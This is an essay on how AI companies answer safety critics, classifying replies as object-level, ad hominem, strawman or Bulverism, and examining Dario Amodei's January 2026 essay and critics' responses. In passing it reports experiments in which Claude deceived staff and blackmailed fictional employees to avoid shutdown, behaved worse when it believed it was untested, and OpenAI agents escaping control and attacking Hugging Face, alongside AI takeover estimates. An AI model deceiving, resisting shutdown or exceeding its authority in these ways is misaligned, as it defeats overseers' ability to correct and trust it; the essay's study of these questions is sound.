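# Whether AI companies may dismiss safety criticism because of who makes it or how it is argued

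## What is being disputed, and in what terms?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable AI systems. All of them have safety critics, people or groups who argue that a company's conduct or its systems are dangerous. Many critics work outside the industry, at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Others work for the companies themselves. When OpenAI served subpoenas on nonprofit critics in 2025, one of its employees, Joshua Achiam, said that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

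Critics complain that AI companies respond to the critics themselves instead of their criticism. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told TechCrunch that OpenAI seemed convinced its critics belonged to a conspiracy led by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. Steinhauser denied this and said that much of the safety community criticises xAI too. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, a February 2026 episode of his podcast Doom Debates, Liron Shapira accused Anthropic's chief executive of "character assassination" for an essay that likened people who expect disaster to religious believers. Critics also complain that companies don't respond to their arguments at all. In the forum thread *How do the CEOs respond to our concerns*, someone asked what the executives' rejection of "our logic" was, and was told that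 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, almost certainly knew the arguments and disagreed with them.

The companies usually respond that some critics are unreliable or have an interest in the outcome, and that a few would stay unsatisfied whatever a safety test showed. Their executives also see themselves as targets. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had angrily denied wanting to control the AI industry, and had objected just as strongly to the label "doomer". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric at a time when some of them faced personal attacks. People also question the companies' motives. When OpenAI's models escaped its control in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, one of its partners, a social-media user quoted in Platformer's *A big week for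 AI denialism* dismissed the episode as "a marketing pitch".

### Object level and meta level

An objection can be object-level, addressing a claim, its evidence or its reasoning, or meta-level, addressing the person arguing or how they argue. A meta-level objection leaves the claim itself unanswered. Shapira, talking with Harlan Stewart of MIRI, described the difference as "two separate ratings", one for whether you agree with somebody and one for how well they take part in the debate. He could imagine disagreeing with Amodei's essay and still congratulating him on his contribution, but he ended up giving him low marks on both. He thought most people let the first rating determine the second, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees with them must be an idiot. The critics accuse companies of the opposite mistake, rating a claim lower because of who holds it or how they express it.

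Slate Star Codex's *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018) calls this kind of argument "meta-debate", and its examples from the American dispute over gun control fall into two groups. A motive objection cites a speaker's interests, funding, loyalties or psychology, such as the claim that senators who oppose gun control are in the pocket of the gun lobby. A procedural objection cites tone, timing, channel, method or failure to follow a process, such as the claim that it is insensitive to raise gun control hours after a mass shooting. You could accept both claims without learning anything about whether gun control works. The essay does not count such remarks as bad arguments about guns, since they are arguments about something else. Its concern is that people enjoy them more than dull questions of fact, and that they crowd those questions out.

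### The names of the mistakes

Most of the other terms come from logic textbooks. An *ad hominem* is a reply that attacks the speaker. In the stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, someone rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because police once arrested her for hunting without a licence. An ad hominem is *circumstantial* when it cites the speaker's interests or affiliations, as when someone dismisses factory owners' pollution studies because the owners stand to gain from them. In *How to Disagree*, Graham (2008) gives the example of a senator who argues for raising senators' salaries and a reader who answers that of course he would say that. Graham grants the retort some relevance but ranks it one step above name-calling, because the reader hasn't said what is wrong with the senator's argument.

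Philosophers disagree over whether the ad hominem is a fallacy. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, argues that a fallacy has to be a mistake in reasoning, and that most personal attacks contain no reasoning. In one of his examples, from 1970, an MP made a correct point about the range of a government plane, and the Canadian prime minister responded with a joke about the MP's drinking. The prime minister changed the subject without inferring anything. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* similarly treats a personal attack as only a claim until the speaker concludes from it that the other person's view is unlikely. On this view, a company spokesman commits no fallacy if he mentions that a critic takes money from a rival and leaves the audience to draw its own conclusion, but he hasn't answered the criticism. Slate Star Codex adds that people who shame an opponent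 usually know they have refuted nothing, and want to show bystanders what happens to people who hold that view.

The *genetic fallacy* is concluding that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. Her reason is unimpressive, but it does not show that the position is wrong. If the position had cost her campaign money, we might admire her courage, but that would not show that she was right. (Logic texts differ on whether inferring that she was right also counts as a genetic fallacy.) Similarly, when a safety researcher gives up valuable shares to speak out, the sacrifice does not show that the criticism is correct.

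*Bulverism* is C. S. Lewis's word, from the 1940s, for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining why they hold the mistaken belief. In his example, a man says that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his wife replies that he says so because he is a man. Someone who commits the genetic fallacy infers from a belief's origin that it is false, whereas a Bulverist assumes it is false without any argument.

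Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is probably the best-known safety critic, argues in *Bulverism* that the fault is explaining what went wrong in people's minds before explaining why they are wrong. Arbital, a reference site he wrote for, allowed psychological explanations. Contributors could speculate about why people believe in UFOs, provided that they first linked to a case against UFOs and then labelled the speculation as speculation. A safety critic who attributes an executive's optimism to his shareholding before showing that the optimism is misplaced breaks this rule as much as a company that does the same to a critic.

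The last two terms describe replies that do attack a claim, but the wrong one. A *strawman* is a distorted version of an opponent's position, attacked in place of the real one. For example, someone says that industrialisation causes global warming, and the reply refutes the idea that industrialisation causes every human ill. A *weak man* is the weakest position that people on one side really hold, attacked as if it represented the rest. An example is dismissing all opposition to gay marriage because one blogger argued that, if it were allowed, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. Aikin and Casey (2014) give this example in *Don't Feed The Trolls* and see no harm in refuting the blogger, since bad arguments can have many adherents and clearing them away is useful. The fault lies in using the easy win to close the discussion early, or to suggest that everyone else on that side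 reasons as badly.

### One criticism and eight replies

Suppose a company sends its new model 200 different requests for help with cyberattacks, each of them once. The model complies with two, or 1 per cent, and the company announces that the test justifies a release. A critic objects that real attackers ask more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The company might answer her in any of these ways.

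| The company's reply | Kind of reply | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| "We have now sent every request a hundred times, and the model refused the same 198 every time." | Object-level objection | Whether the 200 requests resemble what attackers ask for, and how much harm the other two could do |
| "Her institute takes money from an investor in our main rival." | Motive objection, and a circumstantial ad hominem | What happens when an attacker tries again |
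| "She is a crank." | Ad hominem | Whether her arithmetic is right, which a crank's can be |
| "She posted this the night before the launch and never wrote to us first." | Procedural objection | Whether the model is safe to launch in the morning |
| "She got the idea from a film about hackers, so it is wrong." | Genetic fallacy | Whether the idea is true, wherever she met it |
| "Some people cannot bear new technology, and that is why she misreads our test." | Bulverism | Whether she misreads it |
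| "She wants proof that the model can never do harm, and no product could pass that." | Strawman | Her actual objection, that one attempt per request is too few |
| "One of her supporters thinks the model is already plotting against us. That is the opposition to this release." | Weak man | Her own argument, in which nothing plots |

Only the object-level reply addresses her reasoning. It challenges the assumption of independence, because if the model refuses the same requests every time, the 63 per cent figure does not apply to them. The reply could still be bad. Graham says that a reply's place on his ladder sets an upper limit on how convincing it can be but no lower limit, and the same is true of this table. But the critic can respond to an object-level reply by asking for the logs or writing a better set of requests.

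The strawman is the easiest of the other kinds to mistake for an object-level answer, because it contains a claim and a sound refutation of it. One check is whether the critic would recognise the claim as hers. The kinds also overlap. For example, the remark about the rival's investor becomes a genetic fallacy once the company adds "so one attempt per request was enough".

Suppose the critic works for the company. Her job doesn't affect whether her arithmetic is right. But if she says she watched colleagues delete the bad results, her credibility matters, because outsiders would have to take her word for it. Saylor Academy's *Ad Hominem* distinguishes an argument, which stands on its own, from a witness's testimony, which does not.

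### Three separate questions

Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether the criticism is true, whether it deserves attention, and whether the critic behaved well. In the invented case, whether the criticism is true depends on how the model responds to repeated requests. Whether it deserves attention depends on how likely the critic is to have found a problem, how bad that problem would be, and how much work it would take to check. Sending 200 requests a hundred times over takes little effort, so even a critic with a poor record might be worth a day's work. Judging the critic's conduct means asking whether she wrote to the company first, quoted the test fairly, or broke a promise by publishing. Her criticism could be entirely correct even if she behaved badly.

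Meta-level remarks, about who is arguing or how, have a recognised use in deciding which arguments deserve attention. Slate Star Codex says their proper function is to "guard the debate". You could spend weeks rebutting what creationists say about radiocarbon dating, and meta-debate is how you learn that they are seldom good partners for that exercise. Aikin and Casey reach a similar view by asking when it is a mistake to be too charitable. Their answers include cases where a reply would take more time than there is while clearer issues wait, and where it would encourage the same speaker to produce more bad arguments. These are reasons for not replying, and a company that relies on them has not shown that the criticism is false. If it talks as though it had, it is presenting a judgment about whether to reply as a judgment about whether the criticism is true.

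Conduct causes the same confusion, among critics as well as companies. Graham would rather an author be flippant and correct than grave and wrong. Shapira acknowledges that his complaint about the "religious" label is a meta-level one. If he is right, Amodei treated his opponents unfairly, but that does not settle whether Amodei or his opponents have the better estimate of the danger.

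## How did Anthropic's chief executive describe safety critics, and how did they reply?

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the dangers of AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million AI workers, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would have to ask whether they were hostile. Amodei thinks it would be absurd to dismiss this risk, and complains that many American policymakers do.

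Before he describes the dangers, he gives advice on how to discuss them. He says people should acknowledge uncertainty and governments should intervene as narrowly as they can, but his first recommendation is to "avoid doomerism". By this he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more loosely, thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He grants that many people have thought about the subject soberly for years. He is criticizing the public argument of 2023 and 2024, when worry about AI was at its height. He returns to the pessimists later, when he discusses the risk that AI systems will act against people on their own initiative.

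| Amodei's remark about the pessimists | Kind of objection | Why |
|---|---|---|
| They think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way | Motive objection | It concerns the psychology behind the belief |
| The least sensible of them came to the fore, often through sensationalist social-media accounts | Procedural objection | It concerns channel and tone |
| Their language recalled religion or science fiction and put people off | Procedural objection | It concerns tone |
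| They made a backlash inevitable, so the issue became polarised and gridlocked | Procedural objection | It concerns the political effects of how they campaigned |
| They called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it | Object-level objection, but a thin one | It concerns evidence, though he doesn't say which actions he means or what evidence was missing |
| The belief that doom is inevitable is false and self-fulfilling | Object-level as to "false", but not as to "self-fulfilling" | The second word concerns what happens if people believe it |
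| People who don't build AI systems every day badly misjudge how often neat theories fail | Neither motive nor procedural | It concerns competence |
| Their main argument hides assumptions | Object-level objection | It concerns the reasoning |

The only motive Amodei attributes to the pessimists is something like religious feeling. He never suggests that anyone is pessimistic for money or out of loyalty to a rival.

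The remark about people who don't build AI systems is the hardest to classify. Amodei says more than a decade of working on AI has taught him that people keep guessing wrong about how a model will behave in situations its training didn't cover. If he is right, that is a reason to distrust long chains of theory, but outsiders have to take his word for it. It is also as much a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety as confident predictions of disaster, which Amodei accepts, since his own worry depends on models being unpredictable. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar remark about Eliezer Yudkowsky in a clip that Shapira included in his podcast, calling him "a little bit of a prophet of doom" who was not close enough to the details of the technology.

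Altman said whom he meant, but Amodei gives no name, book or quotation that would identify the doomers. He is more careful about this in his footnotes. After describing the opposite extreme, the view that AI could never turn on anyone because it only does what people train it to do, he adds in a note that he doesn't think this is a straw man, since he understands that the AI scientist Yann LeCun believes it. In another note he discusses Bill Joy, who argued 25 years ago for giving up whole areas of technology. Amodei finds Joy too pessimistic, but also prescient and compassionate.

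### The argument Amodei answers

Amodei also addresses the pessimists' reasoning. In his summary, they argue that companies train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and that gaining power helps with nearly all of them. They conclude that the model learns either to want power or to reason about each new task in a way that leads it to seek power, and that it then seeks power in the real world too, at humanity's expense.

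He objects that this is "a vague conceptual argument" that people mistake for proof. In his experience, nobody can reliably work out from first principles what a model will learn from millions of training environments. He also thinks the argument assumes that an AI must pursue one narrow goal as a pure consequentialist, choosing its actions only by their results.

Amodei says Anthropic's research points the other way. A model first learns from an enormous volume of human writing, from which it picks up a range of humanlike characters, or "personas". Later training seems mostly to select among these characters rather than give the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to go about its work, so the model doesn't have to decide for itself that power would be useful. In a footnote he says the argument makes other assumptions too. He thinks they should make people less worried about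 this particular story and more worried about unforeseen behaviour.

He then accepts a weaker form of pessimism, which he calls more moderate and more robust. AI models, he says, already develop strange behaviour for many reasons. Some of it will be coherent and persistent, especially as models take on longer tasks, and some will be destructive. As models become more capable, the harm could spread from individuals to all of humanity. He doesn't claim certainty or rely on any one story of how this would happen. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve extinction because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game which it wins by killing everyone else.

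Amodei supports this with experiments on Claude, Anthropic's model. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined the employees who gave it instructions. When they told Claude it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the off switch. He concludes that misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers didn't intend) is a real risk "with a measurable probability". He gives no number and denies that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is even probable.

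### What the critics objected to

Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, thought the essay repeated a strategy that the AI industry had followed for two years. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his summary of that strategy in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Stewart, companies strawman their critics and make them look like cranks, without specifying which critics they mean. They dismiss arguments as too theoretical, and define empirical evidence so narrowly that the only option left is to press on and see what happens. They ask for definitive proof that their project will destroy the world, when they should have to show that it won't. And they predict superhuman minds within a few years while suggesting that this leaves enough time for trial and error.

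Stewart told Shapira that nobody can defend themselves when Amodei doesn't name his targets. Shapira suspected this was deliberate. He said Amodei had discussed the subject in depth with Yudkowsky and others from MIRI in 2014, and so knew their best arguments. Shapira admitted that some people who expect an AI apocalypse really are religious, but said an honest opponent looks for the people with the strongest argument.

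Stewart responded to the "too theoretical" criticism by saying that every prediction needs some theory to connect what people have observed with what they haven't, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligent AI. Stewart added that Amodei should publish any inside knowledge he had that refuted the pessimists. Shapira read Amodei more charitably, as simply being unconvinced and saying what would convince him.

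The complaint about the burden of proof is partly right. Amodei says a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to make significant sacrifices, so he doesn't wait for proof before taking precautions. He says strong government action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", because laws coerce people who doubt the danger and might be right. But he doesn't ask for comparable evidence that continuing to build is safe, which is the evidence Stewart wants.

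Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, accused Amodei of attacking his weakest critics. Greenblatt agreed that some people who think the risk is very high are unreasonable and sensationalist, but said the same is true of some people who think it is low, and that Amodei wouldn't want to be lumped in with them. He thought attacking weak critics was especially dangerous in an essay like Amodei's, which seemed partly meant to reassure the world about Anthropic's own conduct.

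Greenblatt put the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40 per cent. He also said that members of Anthropic's alignment science team think the risk is much higher than Amodei does, and he wished that Amodei had engaged with their views. If he is right about the team, this weakens the remark about people who don't build AI systems every day, because these team members work with such systems for a living and are still pessimistic.

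Greenblatt also disagreed with the substance of Amodei's argument. Amodei reasons mostly from present models and imagines AI somewhat more capable than the best humans. Greenblatt worried about what comes soon afterwards, when AI systems take over AI research and produce successors far more capable than any human. He thought those successors would be much better at pursuing long-range goals, and that humans would often be unable to understand what they were doing. If so, we might learn little about them from evidence about the personas of current models.

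Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called "doomerism" a slur, or at least an ad hominem. He thought Amodei used "quasi-religious" to lower the status of anyone much more worried than himself, and to keep other people from saying the same about him. Mowshowitz also argued that any accurate account of very powerful AI will sound like science fiction, and pointed out that Amodei begins his own essay with a scene from *Contact*.

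The critics disagree about the word "doomer". According to Shapira, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI hate it and regard it as a weapon against them. Stewart dislikes it and tries not to spread it, but he sympathises with journalists who need a quick name for an unfamiliar group, and he thinks the fight over it is probably lost. Shapira minds "religious" much more. He can live with "doomer" because about three-quarters of the ordinary people he talks to nod along when he says that AI might kill everybody.

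Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about what caused the political backlash. Amodei blames the sensationalists. Mowshowitz says it came mainly from a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and he names the investor Marc Andreessen as one of its architects. He adds that people tend to treat a warning as overblown when the disaster hasn't happened yet. Neither man offers evidence that would settle the matter, such as lawmakers' own accounts of why they lost interest. But Amodei writes in a footnote that the public is very concerned about AI and that policymakers are not. If alarming language had put people off, one might expect the public to have become less concerned too. Stewart complained that by calling people quasi-religious, Amodei was adding to the backlash he regretted.

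Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, accused Amodei of applying a double standard. Amodei warns that believing in doom is self-fulfilling, but later writes that he can't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop building AI. Bensinger thought the second belief was a much more classic example of a self-fulfilling one. He also thought Amodei had reversed the burden of proof, requiring sceptics to prove that nobody could make AI safe but requiring optimists to prove that countries could reach an agreement.

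The critics also made the kind of objection they were complaining about, though this doesn't make them wrong about Amodei's essay. Stewart compared the industry's appeals to uncertainty with those of the tobacco companies, whose internal documents later showed that they had deceived the public. He called this the most cynical interpretation, and suggested as an alternative that Amodei's financial incentives had affected his reasoning without his noticing. Mowshowitz accused Andreessen of deliberate bad faith. Bensinger once summarised the views of Amodei and a group of people around a large philanthropic funder, then explained that he had worded the summary to bring out what he saw as their flaws. Another participant in that discussion thought that parts of the summary described Anthropic's leaders reasonably well, but said that it misrepresented the funder's staff.

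Most of them praised parts of the essay. Stewart was glad that Amodei had explained his views at all. Stewart and Greenblatt both agreed with Amodei's broadest message, that the stakes are very high and things could end badly. Greenblatt also admired Amodei's courage in calling for limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, which he thought might hurt Anthropic politically. Mowshowitz thought the essay was good in many respects and thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading it.

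### Did he describe their position correctly?

The strawman charge can be tested against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make their case. The title predicts what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligent AI, but leaves open whether anybody will.

Stewart's own estimates have the same form. He told Shapira that the probability of disaster was more than 90 per cent if someone built such an AI with current techniques. He put the overall probability of disaster lower, between 60 and 90 per cent, and said 75 when Shapira asked for a single number. If building it that way would lead to disaster at least 90 per cent of the time, and the overall risk is 75 per cent, then the chance that someone does so can't be higher than 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 83 per cent. Stewart's figures therefore imply at least one chance in six that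 nobody does. He said that most of his optimism came from this possibility. "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing," he added.

So "believing doom is inevitable" misdescribes these critics. Later in the essay, Amodei says the pessimists claim that AI systems will inevitably seek power once they become intelligent and independent enough. This claim is also conditional, and it is closer to what MIRI's people think, though "inevitably" still overstates a figure like Stewart's.

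Amodei and the critics disagree about whether anyone can stop the development of superintelligent AI. The critics think that building it with present methods would almost certainly be fatal. Amodei thinks that somebody will build it whatever the rest do, and he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Anyone who accepted both claims would have to conclude that humanity is doomed, but each side rejects the other's claim, so neither believes that doom is inevitable. Amodei's description would fit the critics only if they also accepted his claim that somebody will build it regardless.

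Yudkowsky answered the point about a "single, coherent, narrow goal" in a post that MIRI circulated and Mowshowitz reproduces. Pessimists often use the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky said that they chose one goal because it makes the explanation easier, and that the number of goals makes no difference. Suppose the AI values several things and scores the future like this:

score = 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant mechanical clocks

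An AI would need metal, energy and freedom from interference to increase any of these quantities, even if its goal combined a hundred of them. The argument that power is useful therefore still holds, and Amodei has refuted an assumption that the pessimists don't make. Mowshowitz called this part of Amodei's argument a clear strawman and credited Bensinger with pointing out that a whole book had already explained the pessimists' real position.

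But Yudkowsky's formula doesn't address the other half of Amodei's sentence. An AI that works out which actions will raise its score, and then takes them, is a consequentialist, whether it has one goal or many. Amodei doubts that real models choose actions this way.

The critics replied with arguments about future systems rather than corrections of a misreading. Stewart said companies will end up building AI that compares its options and picks the most effective, because it will outperform AI that doesn't. He thought Amodei's own forecast required such an AI, since a machine that can do any job on Earth must find solutions that were not in its training data. Mowshowitz argued that an AI needn't be consequentialist to seek power, because one that followed rules or cultivated virtues could also conclude that it ought to become more powerful.

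One reader defended Amodei on this point. A programming model could correctly infer that taking over the world would help it finish some software, yet still just write the software, because its training had shaped it to write code and not to maximise the chance that the code gets written. Humans, too, often accept that an argument is logically sound and do nothing about it. The reader didn't think this defence was strong enough to justify building a very powerful AI. But if current methods keep producing models of this kind, Amodei has found a real gap in the pessimists' case. Greenblatt would reply that the methods, or what they produce, may soon change.

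Shapira also complained that Amodei treats the whole argument as a claim about what models learn in training. Shapira thinks its core is the simpler claim that any system good enough at planning to achieve the goals we like will also know how to achieve the ones we don't, however it was made. But he conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares do describe ways training could produce a dangerous AI. On this point Amodei presented a real part of their case as though it were all of it.

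### The case for Amodei

Amodei's defenders can point out that although he insulted some pessimists in his introduction, he then gave reasons for thinking their main argument weak. He also argued for a version of their conclusion. Some people say that companies would catch a dangerous model by testing it before release, and Amodei replied with two findings that a safety critic could use unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test, and when Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe that nobody was testing it, it behaved worse.

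Greenblatt himself said that the sensationalists exist. Mowshowitz admitted that his own side had made mistakes, including the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which he had opposed at the time. He also thought that several proposed laws would have applied to AI systems too small to be worth regulating. Another reader, who found the "quasi-religious" passage slightly underhand, agreed that some people have an apocalyptic streak that deserves criticism, but thought Amodei should also have criticised those who expect AI to be humanity's salvation. Amodei had done so in a footnote to that passage, where he says that prophecies of salvation and of doom are unhelpful for much the same reasons, and that he had made the point about salvation in an earlier essay.

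These defences don't fully rebut the weak-man charge. Amodei introduces the argument about power-seeking as a position "held by many who adopt the doomerism I described above". He doesn't say that everyone who holds it is a doomer, but he mentions no one who holds it soberly, even though he has just said that sober people have studied these risks for years. A reader new to the subject would probably conclude that the strongest pessimists are cranks.

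Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, thought Amodei might have a good reason for keeping this distance. In a dispute with Bensinger, he said he often meets people who dismissed AI risk after encountering MIRI and took it seriously only when someone else explained it. He suspected that Amodei was trying to reach such people by signalling that he was not one of "those MIRI people". Another participant doubted this, since most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI. Alexander's explanation could account for "quasi-religious" as a tactic, but it doesn't show that the description is accurate.

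Some readers also thought the critics had misread Amodei. Greenblatt had said that Amodei strongly implied that Anthropic "has this covered", meaning that the risk would be tolerable if Anthropic were in the lead with a little time to spare. Greenblatt disagreed, and put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20 per cent even if Anthropic were three months ahead. One commenter didn't think Amodei had implied this about Anthropic, because he says that legislation is the only solution and that the rules society adopts worry him most. The commenter argued that this would be odd if Amodei believed a responsible company could handle the problem alone. But the commenter conceded that Amodei seems to want laws mainly to make other companies behave as well as Anthropic does, which suggests he thinks Anthropic's present efforts are roughly enough.

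Anthropic's staff don't appear to have answered the January critics in public, but a statement one of them made in September partly supports Greenblatt. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate above 10 per cent within ten years. Trent is critical of the company and describes existential risk as its marketing department. Hubinger's figure is well below Greenblatt's 40 per cent and covers only ten years, but it is still a substantial risk, and it comes from someone who builds AI systems for a living.

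### The September essay

In September 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. This was a change from January, when he saw a path only to "a slight moderation", mainly by denying chips to authoritarian countries so that democracies could take more care. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he now proposes that independent evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states where they can.

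This brings him closer to the policies his critics support, although he still isn't asking anyone to stop. It doesn't change how he treats the critics. According to Mint, he took the new position because AI is becoming better at developing more advanced AI, which could take progress beyond what humans can understand or control, and because OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. The first reason is close to what Greenblatt had accused him in January of neglecting, but Mint's summary doesn't mention Greenblatt or any other critic, or any retraction of what Amodei had said about them.

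Amodei uses the word "doomerism" again, this time in quotation marks, as one of the things people accuse Anthropic of when it warns about AI, along with hype and trying to capture its regulators. He could fairly say that he has followed his own rule from January, to support stronger measures once there was stronger evidence of concrete danger. His critics could answer that they had objected to that rule from the start because it meant waiting for something like the Hugging Face attack.

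## When does the source of a criticism bear on whether it is right?

Amodei called some pessimists quasi-religious, and his critic Harlan Stewart suggested that money had affected Amodei's reasoning. Both remarks are about why someone holds a belief, and on the strictest view, neither is evidence of how dangerous AI is. The sociologist Robert Merton stated this view for science in a 1942 essay on the norms he thought scientists hold each other to. One norm, which he called universalism, requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality, religion, class or character of the person making it. Merton had Nazi Germany in mind, and pointed out that a Nuremberg decree could not invalidate the Haber process, a method of making ammonia invented by a chemist of Jewish descent.

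Merton thought fraud was rare in science because other experts can check the results, and he saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually honest. Universalism, the norm of judging a claim without regard to who makes it, therefore works best where rivals can repeat the experiment. Critics of an AI company often can't repeat its experiments, because the company holds the model, the test and the records.

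C. S. Lewis defended a similar rule for argument in general. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints from his essay on Bulverism, a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank, but you suspect him of wishful thinking. Lewis says that you can find out only by working through the sum yourself, not by examining the man's psychology. His wishes don't matter if the arithmetic is right, and you may ask what made him so bad at it only after you have found a mistake.

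Lewis was thinking mainly of Freudians, who traced people's beliefs to hidden complexes, and Marxists, who traced them to class interests. He asked whether such origins taint every belief or only some. If they taint every belief, they taint Freudianism and Marxism too. If they taint only some, we need a way to tell which, and we can't do that by asking what the thinker wishes were true, because some of the things people wish for are true. Lewis concluded that we have to look at the reasoning. He also noticed that anyone can make this kind of accusation. A critic can say that an executive plays down the danger because he owns shares, and the executive can say that the critic exaggerates it because an institute pays her to warn about it. Both could be right about each other's motives without settling how large the danger is.

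Groothuis (2023), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Reasoning*, agrees with Lewis but allows an exception for a speaker's character. If Jane is a known pathological liar, a claim carries less weight coming from her than from an honest person.

This exception does not apply in Lewis's example, because the doubter can see the accounts. If the man claimed a large balance but refused to show any figures, the doubter would have no sum to check, and the man's habit of exaggerating might be the best evidence available.

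### When a personal objection is reasonable

Logic textbooks usually count three kinds of personal attack as fallacies: plain abuse, the circumstantial ad hominem, and the *tu quoque* ("you too"), which answers criticism by pointing out that the critic has done the same thing. Hitchcock doubts that these are fallacies, and not only because he thinks most personal attacks contain no reasoning. On the definition he uses, a fallacy must always be a mistake, occur fairly often in real arguments, and deceive people, so a move that is sometimes legitimate is not a fallacy.

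He also shows that for most of its history the phrase *ad hominem* meant arguing from what your opponent already accepts, not insulting them. John Locke described it in 1689 as pressing a man with the consequences of his own principles. Such an argument is sound, but only against someone who holds those principles. Zvi Mowshowitz's remark about *Contact* was an argument of this kind. Amodei would have to explain why his own use of science fiction was different, or drop his complaint about other people's. Someone who objects to both uses learns nothing about AI from the argument.

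Hitchcock defends the tu quoque on the same grounds. In his classic case, from an 1826 logic book, a sportsman accused of barbarity for killing hares for amusement asks his accusers why they eat meat. They then have to say how killing for food differs from killing for sport, though his question doesn't prove that hunting is acceptable. Similarly, if a critic wants a company to publish all its test results, the company could ask why her own institute keeps its data private. She might have a good answer, for example that the data would identify people who spoke to her in confidence. If she has none, she is inconsistent, but the company still hasn't justified its own secrecy.

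Hitchcock even defends some personal attacks. When Brigitte Bardot campaigned against the Canadian seal hunt in 2006, an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper listing her French convictions for inciting hatred and asking whether she was really a champion of compassion. According to Hitchcock, press reports attributed no argument to her, only an appeal to end what she called a massacre. He considers her fitness as a spokeswoman a fair subject because she got attention mainly for being famous. His paper *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* makes the general point that someone who doubts a claim made on a person's say-so is responding to a statement, not an argument.

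This is right about Bardot, but only because she offered no argument. If she had published figures on how long seals take to die, the letter would not have answered them. Hitchcock does find one writer who judged the quality of someone's thinking from facts about the person. Adam Smith told his students that the philosopher Shaftesbury had a feeble body, and that people with such delicate bodies find abstract reasoning too tiring.

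Douglas Walton, who wrote extensively about ad hominem arguments, instead treated the personal attack as a kind of argument that can be strong or weak. He proposed critical questions to help hearers judge its strength. Is the allegation about the person true? Does the person's character matter in this kind of discussion? Does the attacker want us to reject the claim outright, or only to give it less weight beside the other evidence?

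The company in the earlier example said that its critic's institute took money from an investor in a rival. Under Walton's questions, the company should first show that the payment happened and then explain why it matters. Explaining why it matters is easier if the critic is reporting something she saw than if she is publicly showing how she multiplied probabilities. The company would find Walton's last question hardest, since a payment could at most justify giving her word less weight, and the company wants people to ignore her. But Walton's questions don't determine how much less weight to give it.

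In *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* (2013), Audrey Yap raised a problem for both Hitchcock and Walton. She argued that a personal attack can make hearers trust a speaker less even when they recognise that the attack is irrelevant, because biases, especially unconscious ones, still affect how much they believe the speaker. If this is right, an attack does the most harm when it fits a prejudice the audience already holds, and a critic can't undo the harm just by pointing out the fallacy.

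Yap's argument makes Hitchcock's position less reassuring, because a spokesman who only mentions a critic's funding may still damage her credibility, and he can truthfully say that he never claimed she was wrong. Yap's argument is philosophical, and only experiments could measure the size of the effect.

### Testimony and checkable argument

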